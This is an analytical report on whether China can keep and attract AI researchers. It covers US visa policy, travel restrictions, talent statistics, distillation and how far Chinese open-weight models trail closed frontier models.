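Chinese researchers have less financial reason to leave than they used to. Damien Ma told The News International that compensation at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. He may be right about many jobs, but his remark is not a salary survey, and American companies still make the largest offers to a few top researchers.

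Shares can be better than salaries at keeping staff, who usually have to stay for several years to receive the full award. 凤凰网 reports that Moonshot raised money at a valuation of $35 billion in the summer of 2026 and has applied to list in Hong Kong. An engineer with 0.01% of the company would own shares worth $3.5 million on paper, and a listing would make them much easier to sell. Little public data exists on how widely Chinese AI and chip companies give shares to ordinary researchers, so it is hard to say how many stay because of them.

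The government has also begun to restrict travel. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before going abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026).

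*China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), a Fortune article, relies on the same Bloomberg report, so it is not separate confirmation. Nusca adds that the restrictions cover some founders, researchers and executives, but that nobody outside the government seems to know which ranks or roles are affected. China has long held the passports of some academics and managers of state companies, but extending such controls to private AI companies is new.

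A case from April 2026 makes the report more believable. Chinese officials demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. They also stopped the company's co-founders from leaving China. But this was a dispute over one sale, so it does not show how many ordinary researchers need permission to travel.

The public exit rules that took effect on 15 September are narrower than the reported approval system. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) explains that the government can stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export or import rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. China's internet regulator said the rules were not aimed at ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on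 citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes the target more broadly, as citizens whom officials consider a potential threat to technology security.

These measures cannot explain the 69% retention rate, because they came after the NeurIPS 2025 conference. They could raise later figures by keeping people in China who would rather leave. They could also deter researchers abroad, who would have to consider whether they could still attend conferences or see family overseas after moving back. Ma told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

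## Will tighter US visa rules send researchers to China?

Tighter US visa rules will probably keep more Chinese researchers in China, but there is little evidence so far that the rules are sending foreign researchers there. The Carnegie figures can't settle the question yet, because most people in the sample chose where to study and work years before the current restrictions.

### Why the effects take years to appear

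The career of Priya, a hypothetical student from Chennai, gives an idea of the delay:

- **December 2020:** In the last year of her first degree, Priya applies to doctoral programmes in the US.
- **August 2021:** She starts at the University of Illinois.
- **May 2025:** She submits a paper to NeurIPS.
- **September 2025:** NeurIPS accepts the paper. That same month, President Trump announces the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas.
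- **December 2025:** She presents her work in San Diego. The conference ran from 1 to 7 December, according to Altmyer (2026), in *Illinois AI research among the top five most-published at NeurIPS 2025*.
- **Summer 2027:** She finishes her doctorate and looks for a job.

The study would count Priya as an Indian-origin researcher in the US because of a decision she made before Joe Biden took office. Science graduates can also work for up to three years on their student visas, so she might not need an H-1B until 2030.

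The first students to apply after the fee announcement started their doctorates in autumn 2026, and few of them will have a NeurIPS paper before 2028. People who already have jobs can react faster. A researcher who left Seattle for Shanghai in January 2026 could count as working in China at NeurIPS 2026.

### What the US has changed

Courts have stopped several of the toughest measures.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who it affects most |
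|---|---|---|
| 2020 proclamation on Chinese graduate students | Apparently still in force | Students with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Struck down in June 2026 | Workers hired from outside the US |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | Proposed in August 2026, apparently not final | Companies' new H-1B workers, including graduates of US universities |
| Four-year limit on student visas | Struck down in November 2026, before it took effect | Doctoral students |
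| Pause in immigrant visa interviews | Began in August 2026, with no end date announced | People applying from abroad for permanent residence |
| Research funding cuts | Many grants cancelled in 2025, but Congress rejected the deepest cuts | University researchers |

Only the 2020 proclamation is old enough to have had much effect on the 2025 figures. 凤凰网 reports that Damien Ma called for its repeal in his Washington Post article, which implies it still applies. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University estimated that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year, or about a fifth of those starting science and engineering courses.

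The H-1B is the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees before Trump introduced a $100,000 fee, according to Raymond (2026), *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. A federal judge struck down the new fee on 8 June as a tax that Congress had never authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. A California judge also threw out the policies agencies had used to apply the fee, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

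Few employers paid the first fee. It exempted people already in the US on student visas, so it would not have applied to someone like Priya, but its replacement might. The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap on H-1B visas. *U.S. proposes $103,265 fee for new H-1B cap-subject petitions* (Mullick, 2026) notes that this could raise costs for foreign graduates of American universities. The American Immigration Lawyers Association opposes the fee, and its *Take Action* urged people to submit objections by 24 September.

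Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the cap, so the new fee would mainly affect companies. Google could easily pay it for a top researcher, but a start-up with ten employees might hire someone else. Researchers with strong publication records can also apply for an O-1 visa, which is for people of extraordinary ability and has no cap.

The four-year limit would have caused more trouble for universities. Since 1979, foreign students have been able to stay until they finish their courses. Under the new rule, anyone who needed more than four years would have had to apply to the immigration service for an extension (Xinhua, *U.S. judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026). Harvard's president, Alan Garber, called the cutoff "odd" because a typical doctorate takes at least six years (Shugart, *International Students Capped at 4 Years*, 2026).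 A judge blocked the rule the day before it was due to take effect. In November he struck it down as "arbitrary and capricious" (Rahman, *Judge Strikes Down Trump’s New Visa Limit on Foreign Students*).

The pause in immigrant visa interviews probably affects few AI researchers directly. Xinhua's *U.S. State Department pauses immigrant visa applications worldwide* (2026) describes embassies and consulates postponing appointments while staff received training. Most foreign researchers already working in the US apply for permanent residence from inside the country rather than through a consulate.

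Funding cuts could matter more, since federal grants pay many doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,500 grants in 2025, though many were for education and diversity projects, not machine learning. The administration then proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, but Congress approved only a small reduction.

Even a measure that never takes effect can put people off. Garber said of the falling number of international students that "the issue is very often simply uncertainty." In May 2025 the US government promised to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, and three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Someone choosing a five-year doctorate can't know which policy will apply at the end of it.

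### Chinese students who no longer leave

The number of Chinese students in the US was falling well before the latest restrictions. It dropped from about 373,000 in 2019–20 to 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education, which surveys American universities. These figures cover every subject and level of study, so the trend for AI doctoral students may be different.

More recent figures do not separate Chinese students from others. The institute found that new international enrolments fell by 17% in autumn 2025. In July 2026, Garber estimated that the number of international students coming to the US had fallen by roughly 20%, and said the effect was particularly noticeable among postdoctoral researchers.

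Better opportunities at home may explain part of the decline among Chinese students. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to go to the US, but that by 2025 China had many opportunities at the forefront of the field.

Some of the students who avoid the US go to a third country first. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Talent Shortage Drives Big Pay Offers in Singapore* describes Chinese technology companies recruiting AI graduates at two Singaporean universities. Two-thirds of the students there are international, and half of those are Chinese. Outstanding recruits with a master's degree or doctorate can now earn around 1.5 million yuan ($220,000) a year, up from about 1 million a year earlier. A Chinese student who chose Singapore over the US could therefore still work for a Chinese company.

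### Chinese researchers who go back

Senior scientists' moves are easy to notice because universities announce them, but nobody has a complete count. *TOP SCIENTISTS ARE CHOOSING CHINA*, in the South African newspaper The Star, found at least 20 prominent scientists and engineers who had moved to China within about a year, and noted that there was no official database of such moves. The South China Morning Post listed ten from the US and UK in the first half of 2026. These lists cover different periods and all of science, so they can't show whether AI researchers are leaving faster than before.

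Some of the moves also happened too early for the recent visa measures to have caused them. In March 2025, six months before the $100,000 fee, Semafor's *China recruits top researchers from US as race for talent heats up* (2025) reported that several acclaimed academics of Chinese origin had returned. A professor may spend a year or more negotiating a new post and moving a laboratory, so these scientists probably began planning to leave before Trump returned to office.

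The best-known recent case in AI is Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. He earned his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua, so his move was a return to China rather than the recruitment of a foreigner.

A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around him stayed in the US and 30% returned to China. That is one person's impression, but it fits the evidence that recent graduates leave more often than established researchers. New visa restrictions would probably affect recent graduates most, but could also lead some Chinese researchers to stay in the US for fear of not being let back in.

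### Researchers from other countries

A machine learning researcher from India or Germany who can't get into the US has many alternatives. Early evidence suggests that China is a minor competitor for such researchers, though most of that evidence is about scientists in general.

In March 2025, the journal Nature asked scientists in the US whether they were thinking of leaving. Three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 who answered said yes, most often naming Europe and Canada as destinations. The respondents chose to take part, which probably exaggerates the share, and thinking of leaving doesn't mean a scientist will move. Applications from US scientists on Nature's job site also rose in early 2025, by about 40% for posts in Canada and 20% for posts in China.

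Both preferred destinations have announced funding for recruitment. The European Union offered €500 million in May 2025 to attract scientists, and Canada followed in December with a C$1.7 billion programme to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. It is too early to say how many AI researchers either will bring in.

The Carnegie Endowment found that the share of Indian-origin researchers working in the US had already fallen between 2022 and 2025. Its published summary does not list where they went instead. Few of them can have gone to China, because only about 76 people in the 2025 sample worked there after earning a first degree outside China and the US.

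Singapore looks more likely than China to benefit. The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th in the study's ranking of institutions, and Nanyang Technological University rose from 29th to 16th. Their many Chinese students could account for much of this, so the rise doesn't show that researchers turned away by the US chose Singapore. South Korea's KAIST climbed twelve places, but the country still has few foreign-educated researchers. As Stan notes, ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of the top rankings, yet Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work.

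Some foreigners choose China. The South African Star quotes Mejed Jebali, a Tunisian studying for a doctorate in AI at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who was impressed by the scale of research and how quickly things get built. He does not mention American visas, and nobody seems to have surveyed foreign AI researchers in China about whether they had first wanted to go to the US.

### Is the US handing China recruits?

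The best evidence that tighter visa rules might send researchers to China comes from an earlier restriction. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), the economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired more people at their foreign offices, especially in Canada, India and China, when the government cut the number of H-1B visas in 2004.

Tighter US visa rules are less likely to send AI researchers to American companies' offices in China today, because those companies have been shrinking their research operations there. IBM closed its Chinese research and development centres in 2024, and Microsoft asked hundreds of its AI and cloud staff in China to consider relocating. An Indian engineer whom an American company can't bring to the US is now more likely to work for it in Bangalore, Toronto or London.

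Garber and others also warn that China is recruiting scientists away from the US, and the well-known departures support that warning. But nearly all of the people who have moved are Chinese, and they don't face the language barrier that keeps many foreigners out.

The evidence so far favours the view that US restrictions mainly help China keep and win back its own researchers. A rough calculation with the Carnegie figures gives a sense of the difference. Suppose the US lost a tenth of the foreign-educated researchers it had in 2025, and they spread across other countries in the same proportions as people from the same background who already worked outside the US:

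| | Chinese first degree | First degree from outside both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the US in 2025 | about 1,250 | about 1,050 |
| Lost by the US | 125 | 105 |
| Share of those outside the US who work in China | 87% | 4% |
| Gained by China | about 109 | about 4 |

China would gain about 27 Chinese-educated researchers for each one from a third country. The calculation probably understates third-country researchers' interest in China, because many of the people it uses for comparison never left home, whereas those in the US have already shown they are willing to move. If third-country researchers were five times as likely to choose China as the calculation assumes, China would still gain only about 20 of them.

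American visa policy may also matter less to China than it once did. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports the Hoover Institution's argument that the US can no longer close its AI talent gap through visa restrictions or export controls alone, because China now produces leading researchers who never trained or worked abroad. Looser visa rules could bring more Chinese students to American universities but would not affect people who had no plans to leave China.

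## Does it matter for China's AI if few foreigners come?

China can probably keep pace in AI models without many foreign researchers, but it needs them to become a world centre for talent. Without them, it may also miss out on some exceptional people and some unpublished know-how, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

The argument that the shortage matters runs roughly like this:

1. A country that hires only its own graduates draws on one population. The US draws on the whole world, including China.
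2. Exceptional researchers are rare, so a country that recruits from a larger population will find more of them.
3. Newcomers bring know-how that nobody has written down, along with contacts abroad.
4. China's AI research is therefore weaker than it would be if more foreigners came.

China could lead the world in AI and still lose something by recruiting so few foreigners, compared with how it would do if it were more open.

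### The pool outside China

China has about 17% of the world's population, so most people with the ability to become top AI researchers were presumably born elsewhere. Many of them never get the chance to do so. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule followed competitors in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Among competitors with the same score, those from low-income countries later published about a third fewer mathematics papers than those from high-income countries. A country that found and trained such people would gain researchers whose ability would otherwise be wasted.

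Among trained researchers, however, more have a first degree from China than from elsewhere. The Carnegie sample contains 5,903 researchers in the first group and 4,377 in the second. If the share of the first group working in China rose by ten percentage points, China would gain about 590 researchers. The same increase in the second group would add about 440.

China has also found it much easier to keep its own graduates than to attract others. Between 2022 and 2025, its retention rate rose steeply, while its share of researchers from elsewhere rose only from 1.7% to 2.7%.

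### How much do exceptional people matter?

Those calculations ignore differences in ability, which may matter most to a leading laboratory. If research ability follows the same bell curve everywhere, doubling the number of candidates doubles the number above any given standard, but the best candidate is only slightly better on average. The best of 10,000 people would on average be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20,000 about 4.0.

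If China could recruit from the rest of the world as easily as at home, it would have about 74% more candidates above any standard it chose. It would mostly gain more excellent researchers. Modelling researchers' ability as a bell curve may understate what China is missing, though, because a few scientists produce a very large share of the most influential work.

China also seems to have a smaller share of the very best researchers. MacroPolo's figures for 2022 show China as the origin of 47% of the top 20% of AI researchers but only about a quarter of the top 2%. This suggests that foreign recruits would matter more at the very top. But China's share of the top 2% had been rising quickly, and the figures are now three years out of date.

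Most research on immigration and innovation comes from the US, and much of it suggests that newcomers add to a country's output. *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* (2022), by Shai Bernstein, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues, found that immigrants made up 16% of inventors but produced 23% of patents. William Kerr and William Lincoln, whose 2010 study Simon cites, looked at cities that relied heavily on H-1B workers. When the US admitted more of these workers, inventors with Indian and Chinese names in those cities produced more patents, with little sign that other inventors produced fewer.

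Newcomers can also displace local researchers. Hundreds of Soviet mathematicians moved to the US after the Soviet Union collapsed. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers published less afterwards. The number of university posts had hardly grown, so the two groups competed for the same jobs.

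Chinese AI employers already have many strong applicants for each good position, so foreign recruits might partly replace local ones. But the field is growing much faster than American mathematics was in the 1990s, which should leave more room for both.

### Know-how that nobody publishes

A paper usually describes the method that worked, but rarely the attempts that failed or what to do when a training run costing millions of dollars starts to go wrong. People learn these things on the job and take them along when they move. Li, the Singapore analyst whom CNA interviewed about barriers between the US and China, called this know-how the "tacit layer" and said it stops spreading when people stop moving.

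Attracting few foreign researchers probably matters more for China's AI than it did a decade ago, because leading American companies publish less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and training method.

An older case suggests how much a country might gain from foreign researchers. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the US. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new people entered those fields.

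China can get much of this know-how from its own returnees. KrASIA describes people such as Yao Shunyu and Yang Zhilin as already leading AI development there. Chinese researchers work at many of the leading American laboratories, so a Chinese company often doesn't need to hire a foreigner to learn how an American competitor works.

Computer chips may be an exception. Simon writes that China still has bottlenecks in fields that depend on tacit knowledge and a mature industry, such as the most advanced semiconductors. Much of that expertise is in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has relied on Liang Mong Song, a Taiwanese engineer formerly of TSMC and Samsung, to lead its move to more advanced chips. Foreign recruits could therefore help Chinese AI more by working on chips than by doing AI research.

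Chinese scientists can also work with foreign researchers who don't move to China. According to Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025), China was the leading partner in AI research for the US, the UK and the European Union in 2024. Writing papers together gives Chinese scientists regular contact with foreign ones, but it probably teaches them little about what companies keep secret.

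### Fewer births

China's supply of young people will shrink, but not soon. Births fell from 17.9 million in 2016 to about 7.9 million in 2025. Doctoral students often publish their first NeurIPS paper in their mid-twenties, so many authors at the 2025 conference were born around 2000, when China had nearly 18 million births. People born in 2016 will turn 25 in 2041, and the much smaller group born in 2025 will turn 25 in 2050.

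China can't offset the whole decline by sending more people to university, because about 60% of young people already go. It could still persuade more students to choose AI, since only a tiny fraction of each cohort goes into research. Foreign recruits would help most in the 2040s, although AI systems may be doing much of the research by then.

### What China already has

The main argument against needing foreign recruits is that China already has the largest pool of researchers of its own, with 57% of the Carnegie Endowment's sample, compared with 13% for the US. 凤凰网 reports that China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the US. This lead reflects China's population, which is more than four times as large. Per head, China awarded slightly fewer of these degrees than the US.

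Brookings argues that China's education system is so large that a small percentage of excellent students is enough. It accepts that quality varies and that many graduates struggle to find suitable work, and critics say the system relies too much on exams and memorisation. University figures support Brookings's argument. 凤凰网 cites The Economist's finding that 4% of NeurIPS 2025 authors took their first degree at Tsinghua, compared with 1% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the leading American university.

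The pattern was similar at another global AI conference, where The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the US for about 32%. Tsinghua alone had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford.

Knowledge also spreads without researchers moving. Engineers in California could use He Kaiming's deep residual networks as soon as they had read the paper from Beijing. Engineers in China could likewise use the transformer, the design behind most current language models, after Google researchers published it in 2017. Companies that release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, let others study and adapt the models themselves. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen.

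DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are good evidence that China can build strong models with few foreigners. But Moonshot's founder and many of DeepSeek's core researchers have experience abroad, so the two companies are weaker evidence that China could have done so without foreign training.

### Three months behind

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best Chinese model that anyone can download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model at the start of December 2026. For each major model with downloadable weights, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a closed model had reached the same score. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparisons over time.

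| Model | Developer's country | Days behind when the weights became public |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first to reach that level, 64 days before the release. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because time had passed, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

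The gap shrinks across the three Chinese models in the table, but three releases are too few to establish a trend. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be wider.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a slightly longer gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. That figure compares open models in general with closed ones, so it measures China's position less directly.

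Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of tests for every generation of models, because each test reflects the period when it was designed. They also judge models by the work people can do with them, and on that basis they think the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

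China's AI is only a few months behind the frontier, so it's hard to argue that the country needs large numbers of foreigners to stay close. The small gap doesn't show that foreigners would add nothing, because it depends on more than the quality of China's researchers.

### Chips and copied answers

American chip restrictions probably make Chinese researchers look weaker than they are. Sheehan and Zhuang say the US has a major edge in access to the most advanced chips, which developers need to train and run models. On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would tighten the restrictions further. With the same hardware as American developers, the Kimi team might already have caught up. Foreign recruits who work on models could do little about a chip shortage, except perhaps find ways to use fewer chips.

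Distillation has the opposite effect. In this technique, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, so Chinese companies can benefit from the work of American researchers without hiring them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to industry. Its report, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes how one such project worked:

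1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model.
2. They translated them with a smaller OpenAI model.
3. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages.
4. They used the examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model further.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the technique was attractive because developers could use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. It can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and developers still need computing power.

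People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. According to AsiaOne, one US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The US government has an interest in blaming copying, and Chinese developers in playing it down. Neither side gave Reuters an estimate of how large the gap would be without distillation.

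Distillation also works better for catching up than for taking the lead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. A country that wants to make those breakthroughs first has more reason to look for exceptional people wherever they live.

### American dependence on Chinese researchers

The US depends on Chinese researchers far more than China depends on foreigners. In the Carnegie sample, about 1,250 people with Chinese first degrees work in the US, slightly more than the 1,214 with American ones. Without those Chinese-educated researchers, the US would have about 2,260 top researchers, little more than half of China's total. China would lose less than 3% of its top researchers if everyone with a foreign first degree left.

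A sudden departure on that scale is unlikely, since most established Chinese researchers have stayed. The bigger risk for the US is that fewer young ones will come. If the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the US had stayed at its 2022 level, the US would have had about 630 more of them in 2025. If they had all come from the group now working in China, the US would still be ahead, by roughly 4,140 to 3,550.

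This calculation shows how much the new ranking depends on where Chinese graduates work. It doesn't isolate the effect of their decisions to stay in China, because part of the fall reflects growth in Chinese research.

The loss would also hurt American universities. Temporary visa holders earned 59% of US doctorates in computer science in 2021, according to Brookings. Over 25 years, more than 50,000 Chinese graduates stayed in the US after earning American doctorates in science and engineering, according to a Georgetown University count cited by Scholars Strategy Network, an association of American academics. Simon argues that the US would need major new investment to replace the work foreign students do in laboratories, and sees little evidence that anyone is providing it.

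According to 凤凰网, Damien Ma wants Washington to revoke the 2020 proclamation because the US relies heavily on Chinese talent for its rapid progress in AI. Sheehan and Zhuang want the US to go further, with more research grants, more certainty about visas and better preparation in high schools.

Repealing the proclamation might have only a modest effect on AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the proclamation kept out nearly 3,000 students across the physical sciences, engineering and computer science. But it probably discouraged others who were unsure whether it covered them. *A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ, describes a student called Hu whose university in Xi'an belongs to a group with links to the defence industry. The proclamation didn't list the universities it covered, and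 Hu put off his American studies for a year.

### The security objection

Some Americans see their country's reliance on Chinese researchers as a danger in itself. The 2020 proclamation accused China of a "wide-ranging and heavily resourced campaign" to acquire sensitive technology, partly for its armed forces. *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), a Fox News opinion article, says universities offer an enormous opportunity for espionage and demands large, rapid cuts in visas for Chinese students.

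The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, said in August 2026 that a continued fall in student visas for Chinese and Indian citizens would "greatly benefit" American students and national security. *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, replied that the center had offered no evidence of a threat.

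The threat of theft is real. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China. But a few convictions can't show how common such theft is among the many thousands of Chinese scientists and engineers in the US. Cutting student visas would also do little to prevent distillation, since a developer can collect a model's answers from abroad.

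Forcing researchers out can also give China the knowledge that US officials want to protect. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communist sympathies. The US let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme.

Simon proposes "smart openness", with strict controls on clearly defined sensitive subjects and open exchange in basic research. This seems better than excluding people by nationality, but sensitive subjects are hard to separate from basic research in AI, because the same improvement in a model's reasoning may help a hospital, a bank and an army.

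### Which of China's goals need foreigners?

China has long planned to rely mainly on its own students. Zwetsloot, in *China's Approach to Tech Talent*, quotes the 2010–2020 education plan, which said China's "great rejuvenation" depended on talent and education. A 2017 government plan added the aim of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that American experts and congressional briefings constantly cite the 2030 goal.

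China does not seem to need foreign researchers to keep pace in AI models, since Chinese companies are already within a few months of the frontier. Taking a lasting lead would be harder, because China would no longer have stronger American models to learn from. It might still manage with its own graduates and returnees, but a wider choice of exceptional researchers would help, and access to advanced chips would probably help more.

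Foreign recruitment does matter for China's goal of becoming a world centre for talent, which Xi Jinping set in 2021. His timetable called for China to be markedly more attractive to outstanding people from around the world by 2030. The Straits Times describes recruiting the world's best scientists as a national priority. Xi's wording requires people from other countries to want to come, so China can't claim success just by having more top researchers than any other country.

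By that standard, China is far behind. The US employs about 26% of the researchers in the sample who earned their first degree outside the US, while China employs under 3% of those who earned theirs outside China. If China's share kept rising by one percentage point every three years, it would still be below 5% in 2030.
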